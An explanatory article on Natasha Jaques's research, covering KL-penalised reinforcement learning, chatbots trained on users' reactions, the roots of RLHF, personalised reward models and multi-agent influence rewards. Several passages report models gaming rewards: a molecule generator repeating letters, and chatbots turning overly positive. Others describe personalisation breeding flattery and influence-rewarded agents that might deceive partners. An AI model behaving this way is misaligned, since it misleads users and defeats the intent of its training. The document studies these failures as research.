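# Natasha Jaques on reinforcement learning from people and alignment with diverse preferences

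## Who is Natasha Jaques, and how did she train chatbots on people's reactions?

Natasha Jaques is a Canadian computer scientist who studies how AI systems can learn from people and from one another. The University of Washington's *Natasha Jaques* page lists two bachelor's degrees from the University of Regina in 2012, in computer science and psychology, and a master's in computer science from the University of British Columbia in 2014. She completed her PhD at MIT in 2019 under Rosalind Picard. In her thesis, *Social and affective machine learning* (2020), she argued that AI adapts better to new situations when it can learn socially from humans and other AI agents. She then held a joint post at Google Brain and the University of California, Berkeley, as Computer Vision News' *Congrats, Doctor!* (2021) reported, and in January 2024 she started the Social Reinforcement Learning lab at the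 University of Washington. She is also a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind and a 2025 fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Its fellowship profile, *Natasha Jaques*, credits her with developing "foundational techniques" during her PhD for training language models on human feedback. Whether she deserves that credit depends on what she and her co-authors built between 2016 and 2020.

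Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, by trial and error or from recorded experience, to choose actions that earn more reward, a number that scores what happened. The system's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given output. They then use RL to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

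A reward model is only an approximation, and a language model trained too hard to maximize its score can end up writing nonsense that scores well. Developers therefore usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, developers sample many outputs from the trained model and average the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the trained model gives each output and the probability the original model gave it. The penalty is zero if training hasn't changed these probabilities.

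### Music and molecules

Jaques first used this penalty in music. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), presented at a machine learning conference the following year, started with a recurrent neural network that had learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs. The network's melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes were in excessively repeated runs. The team wrote a reward based on textbook rules of melody, such as staying in key, resolving leaps, bringing motifs back and not repeating one note too much. Because they knew the rules were incomplete, they also kept a frozen copy of the original network and, at every note, penalized the network in training for departing from the copy's probabilities.

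In all three variants of the method, excessive repetition fell to almost nothing, and the share of notes belonging to a motif rose from 6% to about 70% or more. For comparison, the team trained another network on the rules alone, and it in effect forgot the songs. By the end, the frozen copy assigned the notes this network chose an average log-probability equivalent to a probability of 0.026, about what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give. In a listening test with 192 ratings, people preferred the melodies of all three penalised variants to those of the untuned network.

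The same method had more mixed results on text strings that encode drug-like molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, and the molecules became easier to synthesise, but a broader score of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The team also found that the network could collect reward by repeating the letter N or writing an endless chain of carbon atoms, and they had to add further penalties by hand to stop it. Staying close to the data limits how much a bad reward can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't fix the reward itself.

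### From rules to reactions

Nobody can write down even incomplete rules for most of what people like. *Learning via social awareness* (2018) used facial expressions as the training signal. A web app showed people drawings from a neural network called Sketch RNN while a webcam recorded them, and a detector converted expressions such as amusement, contentment and concentration into numbers.

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 dialog models on a public website and recorded the conversations. Visitors could give explicit feedback by voting a reply up or down, but the team was more interested in implicit feedback from the text people typed anyway. They scored the sentiment of the user's messages, the number of words the user typed, the length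 of the conversation, the number of "ha"s, and how close the bot's reply was in meaning to the user's message. They also rewarded the bot for asking questions, which psychologists consider a listening skill.

Some evidence suggested that such signals track what people value. *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (2019), led by Asma Ghandeharioun and co-written by Jaques, had each bot talk to itself and scored the conversation on a combination of proxies such as sentiment and coherence. These scores had a correlation above 0.7 with human ratings.

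The team used offline RL instead of letting the bots learn live from strangers, so that they could test the bots before anyone else used them. In 2016, Microsoft had deleted a chatbot within a day after it became abusive in conversations with the public. In offline RL, a bot trains on a fixed set of recorded interactions and can't try new actions.

### Why a fixed dataset misleads Q-learning

Q-learning, the algorithm they began with, estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each situation $s$ and action $a$: the total reward to expect after taking $a$ in $s$, with later rewards discounted. Training moves each estimate toward a target,

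$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. In a chat the action is the bot's next word. After the last word of a reply, the next situation includes whatever the person typed back, and this is how a person's reaction reaches the words that came before it.

The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten candidate words are all worth 0, and the network's estimates carry independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. With 20,000 candidates, the size of these bots' vocabulary, it will average about 4. A system that can explore corrects this error when it uses the overrated word and receives a poor reward, but a system trained on a fixed dataset cannot. Most words never appear in the data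 after a given stretch of conversation, so the estimates for them are close to guesswork. Training takes the highest of these guesses and passes it back into the estimates for earlier words.

One of the team's remedies used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They ran the network that supplies the target several times, with different parts off each time, and kept the lowest estimate. The estimates vary much more for words the data barely covers than for words it covers well, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates for barely covered words much more. In a variant called Ψ-learning (psi-learning), they also replaced the hard maximum with a smoother function that is less sensitive to a single inflated estimate.

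The KL penalty made the largest difference. The bot collected, at each token,

$$\frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \log p(a\mid s) - \log \pi(a\mid s),$$

where $p$ is the probability under the pretrained language model, $\pi$ is the probability under the policy in training, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the last two terms are exactly the negative of the KL divergence. The $\log p$ term favours words that the pretrained model finds plausible, which are also the words the dataset is likelier to contain. The $-\log\pi$ term favours variety, since it shrinks toward zero as the policy piles its probability onto one choice.

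In an invented example, a cheerful stock phrase, treated as a single choice, has $r/c = 2$. The pretrained model gives it a probability of 0.01, and training has raised that to 0.9. Its net score is 2 − 4.6 + 0.1, or about −2.5. An ordinary word with $r/c = 0.5$, $p = 0.3$ and $\pi = 0.4$ has a net score of 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9, or about +0.2. This negative score for the phrase does not rule it out. If both were options for the final choice in a conversation, the best policy would weight each by $p\,e^{r/c}$, which is 0.07 for the phrase and 0.49 for the word. The phrase would be more common than in the pretrained model, but the word would still be almost seven times as likely.

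### What the raters thought

For the 2019 study, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on 14,232 exchanges. They paid 90 online workers to chat with the new bots and collected 718 ratings on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The three KL-control bots had total scores between 13.98 and 14.67 across the five scales. Batch Q, which used plain Q-learning on the same data, scored 11.91. It had drifted into asking a question every turn and filling each reply to the 30-token limit with phrases like "where did you say to me?" DBCQ, a rival offline method that draws candidate words from the language model and picks the one with the highest Q-value, scored 10.58. The team had adapted DBCQ from a method for continuous actions and had to leave out a component that they noted may be critical to it, so the margin over Batch Q is more informative.

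They also trained bots on one signal at a time. The bot rewarded for positive user sentiment scored 15.40, and the one trained on manual votes scored 13.00. They attributed the gap to how seldom people voted, but the error ranges of the two scores overlap. A footnote also reports that the tuned bots drew more positive reactions from users than the language model did before any RL, but did not get better quality ratings.

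The second study, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), was a paper for the language-processing conference EMNLP. It had 45,179 exchanges left after profanity and invalid messages were filtered out. Eighty workers gave 600 ratings after longer chats.

| Bot (2020 study) | Total rating, out of 35 | Diversity, out of 7 | User votes (standardised) | Positive reactions drawn from users (standardised) |
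|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned language model | 16.03 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| KL-control Q | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| KL-control Ψ | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| DBCQ | 10.17 | 3.22 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Batch Q | 8.70 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

KL-control again beat the other offline methods, but this time the untuned model came first. From the first row of the table to the third, the reactions targeted in training increase while the ratings and votes fall.

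Jaques and colleagues attributed much of the gap to repetition. They suggested that, with so little data, the bots had narrowed to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. One of their results supports this, since a bot trained only to avoid repeating itself scored 15.48, statistically indistinguishable from the untuned model. They also conceded that their rewards probably did not cover what makes a conversation good. Jaques gave a similar account on the podcast TalkRL around early 2023, describing the bot as "overly positive, polite and cheerful" and joking that it was the most Canadian dialogue agent one could train.

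The 2019 finding on sentiment and votes also weakened. In the second study, the sentiment bot scored 14.40 in total and the votes bot 14.53, each with a margin of about two points. The paper still presents implicit signals as the better source, but the sentiment bot's lead on the single quality scale, 2.60 to 2.53, was well within the noise. Jaques told TalkRL that optimising for implicit signals had worked better than optimising for thumbs up and down, which is a fair description of the first study but not a safe reading of the two together. Implicit signals are still plentiful and easy to collect, but there is little evidence that they produce a better bot.

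Sentiment is a poor stand-in for what people want, and the transcripts suggest that one reason is politeness. In a sample from the 2019 paper, a user thanks the Batch Q bot for a string of gibberish. In another, a KL-control bot makes an irrelevant apology, and the user reassures it that it did a good job. A sentiment detector would presumably count both exchanges as successes. Before the second round of training, the team checked about 30 candidate signals against users' votes. They dropped conversation length, a measure of engagement, because it was no greater for replies that users had voted up.

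Jaques recalled in the same interview that rewards based on a whole conversation were also hard to train on. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), which she led jointly with A. Saleh, addressed this problem. According to the summary on her website, the work made it possible to train on long-term conversational rewards, including one for less toxic language.

### Was this a precursor of RLHF?

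OpenAI's early papers on human feedback do cite this work, and for something specific. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that they were following Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers in using a KL constraint to stop the tuned model from drifting too far. Their modified reward was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

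with $\rho$ as the pretrained model. This is the objective from *Sequence Tutor* multiplied through by $c$, with $\beta$ in place of $c$. A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, included the same term and cited the *Way Off-Policy* paper for it. They gave two purposes for it: to keep the outputs varied, and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained. The second is close to the worry about fixed datasets, moved from the Q-values to the reward model. By the time of InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, the citation had become more general. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, listed the 2019 paper among several that had used human feedback as a reward in dialogue and other domains.

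The reward model came from the work of Christiano, Leike and colleagues in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a network so that the difference between the two clips' predicted rewards gave the probability of each choice, then trained the agent on the predicted rewards. They needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On TalkRL, Jaques distinguished this approach from her 2019 bots, which had no reward model and learned only from reactions to replies that people had seen. A reward model can score any number of new replies, and she thought there was a good argument that this was why OpenAI's approach scaled.

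The results fit that view, although the OpenAI models were also larger and of a newer design. Ziegler and colleagues tuned a model with 5,000 human comparisons, and people preferred its text continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time. Jaques's bots lost the equivalent comparison in 2020. The feedback was also explicit, as Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write and rank responses instead of mining users' reactions.

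The KL penalty also predates Jaques. *Sequence Tutor* takes it from KL control, a branch of control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to papers by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and credits Ziegler's group and others with adopting it for language models, without mentioning Jaques in that account. In 2016, before Christiano's paper appeared, she and her co-authors added the step of using the penalty to keep a model close to a pretrained generative network, and OpenAI acknowledged this. So "foundational techniques" seems fair for the KL penalty but too generous for RLHF as a whole.

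*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF, used to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) also revives Jaques's older combination of token-level Q-values with a KL term. Researchers disagree about the penalty mainly when it comes to training models to reason. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes loosening it only on tokens where the pretrained model is unsure, which improved results on an arithmetic task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites several recent papers that drop the penalty altogether, on the grounds that a model learning to reason step by step has to move away from its starting point anyway. Its own experiments favoured keeping the penalty but periodically replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty does not stop the model from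 learning.

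## How can one model serve people who want different things?

A standard reward model gives a reply the same score whoever is reading it. Jaques and her co-authors objected to this in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024). They asked whose preferences RLHF aligns models with. In their account, a small group of AI researchers picks the values, and developers fit one reward model as if every user shared them. Where users disagree, the model averages over their preferences. Jaques and her co-authors instead wanted pluralistic alignment, which means aligning AI with people whose values and preferences differ, without averaging the differences away.

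The averaging comes from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, the formula that most reward models use to turn rewards into predicted choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

which depends only on the gap $r(A) - r(B)$. Suppose that 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. The fitted model has to predict A 60% of the time, so the gap comes out as ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximizes this reward gives everyone A.

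A KL penalty softens this only if its weight is high. If the pretrained model assigns the two replies equal probability, a penalty weight of 1 leaves the policy choosing A 60% of the time, but a weight of 0.1 pushes that to 98%. Mixing the replies wouldn't help users anyway. A policy that gives A to a random 60% of users and the other reply to the rest pleases 52% of all users (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), fewer than the 60% it pleases by always giving A. To do better, the policy needs some information about who is asking.

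The formula allows for inconsistent people, but it doesn't distinguish inconsistency from disagreement. The gap would be the same 0.41 if everyone had identical tastes and picked A six times out of ten. Averaging can also be worse than majority rule. In a 2025 talk, *Personalization and pluralistic alignment of LLMs via reinforcement learning fine-tuning*, Jaques said it can lead to poor performance for all users. Poddar and colleagues saw this in a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to go to different places. The policy trained on a single reward settled on a wrong goal.

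Even a model that nobody has personalized has default values. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Marwa Abdulhai, Jaques and colleagues gave GPT-3 and other models of that time a psychological questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. They compared the models' answers with those of people with different political views, and found that a well-chosen prompt could shift a model's answers and its behaviour on a later task.

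### How VPL infers what a user wants

Poddar and colleagues proposed variational preference learning (VPL), which uses a few comparisons from the user. Jaques had worked on a related problem in *Basis for Intentions* (2022), inferring a person's goals from a few examples of what they do.

In VPL's language version, the user picks the better reply in each of two to eight pairs. A language model converts each prompt and reply into a list of numbers. An encoder network combines the pairs and outputs a mean and a variance, which define a normal distribution over a hidden vector $z$. The system draws a $z$ from this distribution and feeds it to the reward model along with any new reply $s$, so the score is $r(s,z)$ instead of $r(s)$. Two users with different vectors can get opposite rankings of the same two replies.

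The encoder and the reward model train together to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{the user's choice} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{the user's comparisons}) \,\|\, p(z)\big).$$

The first term is high when the reward model predicts the user's choices well. The second, weighted by $\beta$, uses the same divergence as the KL penalty, here to keep each user's distribution $q$ close to a common starting distribution $p(z)$. This discourages the encoder from giving every user an arbitrary code that would mean nothing for the next user. However, the paper's appendix lists $\beta$ as 0 for the main language tests, so those results came from the first term alone.

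Training a policy on these rewards raises another problem, because comparisons don't determine the rewards' scale. Rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. When a user is consistent, the data also barely constrain the gap between rewards, since a gap of 5 already predicts the choice with 99.3% probability and a gap of 50 can add almost nothing. One user's rewards may therefore be ten times larger than another's for no good reason, and a policy trained on both will mostly learn to please the first. Poddar and colleagues replaced each raw reward with the average probability that the user would prefer a given state to others sampled from the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. This improved results in the maze, though a simpler normalization did about as well on a robot-arm task.

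The team also used VPL to choose which comparisons to ask people for. Some comparisons are useless because everyone answers them the same way, so the team searched for the set whose answers would carry the most information about $z$. In simulation, the policy then performed as well with half as many comparisons.

### How well it predicts people's choices

For the language tests, Poddar and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored replies for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They invented users who each care about one attribute and always prefer the reply that scores higher on it. With two types of user, a VPL reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 74.75% of choices, against 49.84% for the standard model. On the larger Llama 2 7B, the figures were 76.41% and 47.17%, from a single training run. With four types of user, the GPT-2 figures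 were 61.49% and 53.48%.

Part of the two-type gap follows from how Poddar and colleagues built the test. They kept only the pairs of replies on which the two types disagreed, and had both types label them. Any single ranking of such a pair is right for one type and wrong for the other, so a standard model should score about 50%. The comparisons that identified each user came from a small fixed pool, 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, which they likened to a set of survey questions. They tested only whether the reward model predicted simulated choices and didn't tune a chatbot on the rewards, so the language results don't show that anyone would get better replies.

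They did test VPL on carelessly answered surveys. With 25% of the answers flipped, it still beat the standard model, and longer surveys made it more robust. A simple calculation shows why length helps. Suppose there are two types of user and every question separates them. With a quarter of the answers flipped, the majority of eight answers points to the right type about 93% of the time, compared with 75% for two answers (breaking ties by a coin toss). With 50% flipped, the answers contain no information, and VPL did no better than the standard model. When all the users were of one type, VPL did about as well as the standard model, scoring 77.16% against 77.04%.

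NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight, which the Social Reinforcement Learning lab puts in the top 2%. Later tests on versions of the same data found almost no gain. Jaques and her co-authors re-ran VPL for a follow-up, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Kim and Kim (2026) tested it independently in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each paper also proposed a replacement, shown in the last column.

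| User types | Test | Reward model built on | Standard model | VPL | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 49.84% | 74.75% | – |
| Two | Nam and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.12% | 58.37% | 69.40% |
| Two | Kim and Kim | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.25% | 62.37% | 63.28% |
| Four | Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 53.48% | 61.49% | – |
| Four | Nam and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 53.53% | 54.20% | 62.10% |
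| Four | Kim and Kim | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.07% | 57.03% | 61.56% |

The standard model scores well above 50% on two types in both later papers, so their test sets evidently had a different mix of labels, and the comparison with 2024 isn't exact. Knowing the user still improved accuracy. When Nam and colleagues gave a reward model a written description of which attribute each user cared about, it scored 69.10% on two types. VPL achieved almost none of that improvement over the standard model.

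Nam and colleagues suspected that VPL loses too much information when it squeezes a user's comparisons into one vector. Kim and Kim found that the encoder often produced the same distribution for every user. The vector then carries no information about the user, so the reward model ignores it and VPL becomes a single reward model again. This failure, called posterior collapse, is well known in variational autoencoders, the family of networks on which VPL is based. The training objective allows it because the second term is zero when every user's distribution equals $p(z)$, and the first term can still be fairly high if the text of the replies is enough to predict most choices. With four user types, VPL collapsed in all six settings that Kim and Kim tried.

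Collapse alone doesn't seem to explain why accuracy barely differed from the standard model's. With two types, accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the standard model's even in several settings that kept about 90% of the vector's components active. The KL term isn't the obvious cause of the collapse either, because collapse was complete on both models at the smallest of the three weights tested. The small pool of survey questions in the 2024 tests may also matter, since an encoder could learn what each answer reveals without learning much about preferences in general.

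Kim and Kim's replacement builds on a check for whether the encoder has collapsed. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in a user's comparisons creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. A working encoder gives this user a mirrored vector, while a collapsed one gives both users the same vector. Kim and Kim added a training term that rewards mirroring. Together with two other design changes, it raised accuracy by 4.5 points with four user types but only 0.9 with two.

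VPL has had trouble outside language too. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that on two simulated control tasks, a humanoid and a kitchen, VPL's encoder began outputting invalid numbers and training broke down. VPL also predicted new users' preferences less accurately than the paper's own methods did.

### From hidden vectors to written summaries

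Nam and colleagues kept the idea of a reward model that depends on the user but replaced the vector with a short text. In their method, PLUS, one language model summarizes a user's past conversations, and the reward model uses the summary to predict which of two new replies the user will prefer. The summarizer is trained with RL and rewarded according to how good that prediction is. The two models take turns training, so the summarizer learns to include whatever helps the reward model. Summaries from an untrained model were much less useful. In a test with cat lovers and dog lovers, one such summary included only the user's preference for short, factual information.

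With two user types, PLUS did as well as a model that was given the user's true preference in words. With four types, it got about halfway to that model's performance. PLUS also worked better than VPL on unfamiliar subjects. Nam and colleagues trained the methods on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.67% of choices correctly, while VPL predicted 44.83%, which is no better than guessing.

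Real people's choices were harder to predict. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and about 20 language models. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on data from 1,000 of these people and used them to predict the same people's choices in conversations held back from training. PLUS scored 62.9%, VPL 60.4% and the standard model 59.8%. All the personalized reward models did poorly on people who weren't in the training data.

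They also gave PLUS summaries of such new people to GPT-4o, and its replies beat the default ones 72% of the time. Another reward model judged the replies, given each person's survey answers about what they wanted from an assistant. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) later put the accuracy of such reward models at only 60–62% and said this limits their reliability as judges. The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence that the people themselves would have preferred those replies.

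Whatever their accuracy, written summaries have the advantage that users can read and correct them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), by other researchers, instead proposes adjusting a small set of the reward model's weights for each user.

### Learning about the user, and using what it learns

These methods need data about a person before they can help. Multi-turn RL, which trains a language model on the outcome of a whole conversation instead of a single reply, offers a way to collect that data during the conversation. In another 2025 talk, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Jaques described a curiosity reward, which the model receives for learning about its user as they talk. Suppose that a user is equally likely to be any of four types, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A reward for reducing uncertainty would be positive for a question whose answer rules out two types, leaving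 1 bit, and zero for a question that every type answers the same way. VPL's question search also looks for questions that reduce uncertainty, but it picks from a fixed list, while the curiosity-trained model has to work the question into a conversation. Jaques said that the reward significantly improved personalization, including for new users.

A reward for finding things out could also produce a bot that interrogates people, as Jaques's Batch Q bot did in 2019. The same talk covered Generative Adversarial Post Training, which might help prevent this. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell generated examples from real ones and another learns to fool it. It is meant to keep conversations realistic and varied when a model would otherwise exploit its reward.

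Knowing the user is no help if the model then gives its usual answer. Nam, Li and Jaques trained models to make more use of a description they already have. For each prompt $x$ and user description $c$, the model writes one reply with the description in view and another without it, or with someone else's. Training then makes the first kind of reply more likely and the second less likely. They showed that this amounts to maximizing

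$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $y$ is the reply, minus the usual KL penalty. Averaged over users and replies, this ratio is the mutual information between the description and the reply, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Take the prompt "Explain random variables" from a seventh-grader. If the original model is five times as likely to write an explanation with coin flips when it knows the user's age, that explanation has a reward of ln 5, or about 1.6. A textbook definition that is equally likely either way has a reward of 0.

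The training uses no human labels, and the gains were largest for small models. On Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,000 people in five countries, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the description in its prompt but no training had a win rate of 63.5% against the replies people had chosen. Training raised this to 78.8%. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 78.5% to 81.5%, and barely improved on PRISM. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, four AI judges preferred the trained version's replies 54–62% of the time.

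Language models did all the judging in these personalization tests. GPT-4o also wrote the user descriptions, based on the replies each person chose and rejected. The tests therefore measure whether a model follows a stated preference. VPL and PLUS attempt the harder part of the problem, which is finding out the preference, and results on real people are still modest.

### Flattery and shared decisions

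Even if these methods work well, a model that gives people what they want may flatter them or help them with something harmful. Poddar and colleagues raised this problem and suggested two safeguards. Developers could list topics on which the model must not personalize, or they could use VPL's distribution over users to detect unusual preferences and fall back on more universal values. The first seems sensible, although someone still has to decide which topics to list. The second is awkward because unusual preferences aren't necessarily harmful, and VPL was supposed to serve people with minority tastes.

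The evidence on flattery is mixed. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared replies from nine leading models with and without information about the user. On open-ended questions, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating 65.8% of the time on average, but more inclined to accept the user's framing only 26.8% of the time (50% would mean no effect). In moral dilemmas, personalized replies were again more emotionally supportive, with no systematic change in how the models assigned blame. So personalization made these models warmer without making them generally more compliant. However, they weren't trained with VPL or PLUS, and training a model to maximize one user's predicted approval would reward agreement more strongly. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets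 Reality*, did compare methods of personalized preference learning, and found significant losses in safety and reasoning.

A personalized reward model also raises privacy concerns because it has to store something about each person. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training. A system that learns a person's preferences may later change them.

Personalization can't settle a decision that several people have to share. Poddar and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts away the dishes as its owner likes. If two people share the kitchen and disagree, a separate reward for each doesn't determine which cupboard the robot should use. Poddar and colleagues say they don't aim to reconcile differences and point to work on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

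When a system combines people's preferences, they can gain by exaggerating, a problem that personalization mostly avoids. If three housemates want the heating at 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the system takes the average, the third can get 22 by asking for 28. If the system takes the middle request instead, the third housemate gains nothing by exaggerating. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes personalized reward models for users who can each have their own and, for shared decisions, a way of combining feedback that makes honest reporting each person's best strategy.

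## What can AI agents learn from one another and from human partners?

Jaques's chatbots learned from people. She also works on multi-agent RL, in which several learning agents share an environment, so each one's results depend on the others. This is harder than training one agent because each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 possible joint actions at every step.

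In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ndousse, Eck, Jaques and colleagues argued that learning from others can help agents adapt faster to new environments, an idea that runs through much of this work. They found that ordinary RL agents don't do this by default, because they learn only from reward, and seeing an expert open a door earns none. In a game that penalized visiting goals in the wrong order, novices learned from the experts around them only when they had a second task, such as predicting what they would see next. Most of the novices trained to predict outscored the experts, by letting an expert make the mistakes that drew penalties before following it.

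### Paying agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for changing what other agents do. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2019. Each agent $k$ earns a weighted sum of the game's own reward and an influence reward,

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big],$$

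where $a^k$ is the action the agent took, $\tilde a^k$ runs over the actions it could have taken, and $s^j$ is what agent $j$ sees. The first distribution gives $j$'s likely next action in response to what $k$ really did. The second is the average over everything $k$ might have done, weighted by how likely $k$ was to do it. The KL divergence between them measures how much $k$'s choice mattered to $j$.

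Suppose that an agent is equally likely to take either of two actions, and that its partner goes left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other, for an average of 0.5. Either action gives the agent a reward of 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). If the partner ignores the agent, the two distributions are identical and the reward is zero. The reward is also zero if the agent always takes the same action, even if its partner watches closely. Averaged over the agent's actions, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, a measure Jaques later used for personalization.

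The team tested this in two games in which five agents each earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly where few are left. Each agent does best in the short run by letting others clean the river or limit their harvest. The main baseline was A3C, a standard RL algorithm. The team also trained control agents with the same networks but no influence reward, and compared the results with an earlier method that penalized unequal rewards.

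| Method | Cleanup, total reward | Harvest, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Earlier method (inequality penalty) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat A3C and generally beat their controls, but none beat the earlier method in both games. That method had the advantage of letting agents see one another's rewards. In the last version in the table, each agent learned to predict what the others would do, so the agents could train independently.

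Some agents learned to communicate without a channel for it. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour that saw it move could infer that there was an apple outside the neighbour's own field of view. When the team added an explicit channel, each agent sent one of a few symbols at each step. In Cleanup, agents did best when their messages were trained on influence alone, with no reward for apples. Influence was rare, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which suggests that listeners acted on messages selectively.

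An agent rewarded for changing what others do won't necessarily help them. Jaques and her co-authors conceded that an agent might gain influence in uncooperative ways, and that the outcome may depend on the game. They built a small test in which one agent could free another from a box or just eat apples. The A3C agent never opened the box, while the agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs. But the formula would give the same reward for shutting the other agent in a box, if that changed its behaviour as much.

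They argued that messages avoid this problem. A listener can ignore messages and is rewarded only for the apples it collects itself, so it should learn to respond only to messages that help it. The agents that messages influenced more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. However, Jaques and colleagues noted that this might not hold for one-off encounters, where a liar doesn't risk being ignored later. Even in repeated games, messages only have to help the listener on average, which leaves room for occasional deception.

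Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, repeated the concern about uncooperative influence and tried an incentive that took less computation, rewarding agents for paying attention to the same things at the same time. In one game, catching a stag took two agents and earned each 5 points. Only agents with this reward learned to catch it, while the others gathered berries for 1 point each. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) objects that the agents had worked only with their training partners, so they may have learned a private signal, such as looking at an arbitrary spot.

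### PAIRED: learning from an adversary

Another agent can also help by setting suitable training problems. RL agents often fail in environments slightly different from the ones they trained in, and developers can't easily anticipate every case. Randomly generated environments are varied but rarely as structured as a maze. An adversary that tries to minimize the learner's score also falls short, because the surest way to do that is to make the task impossible.

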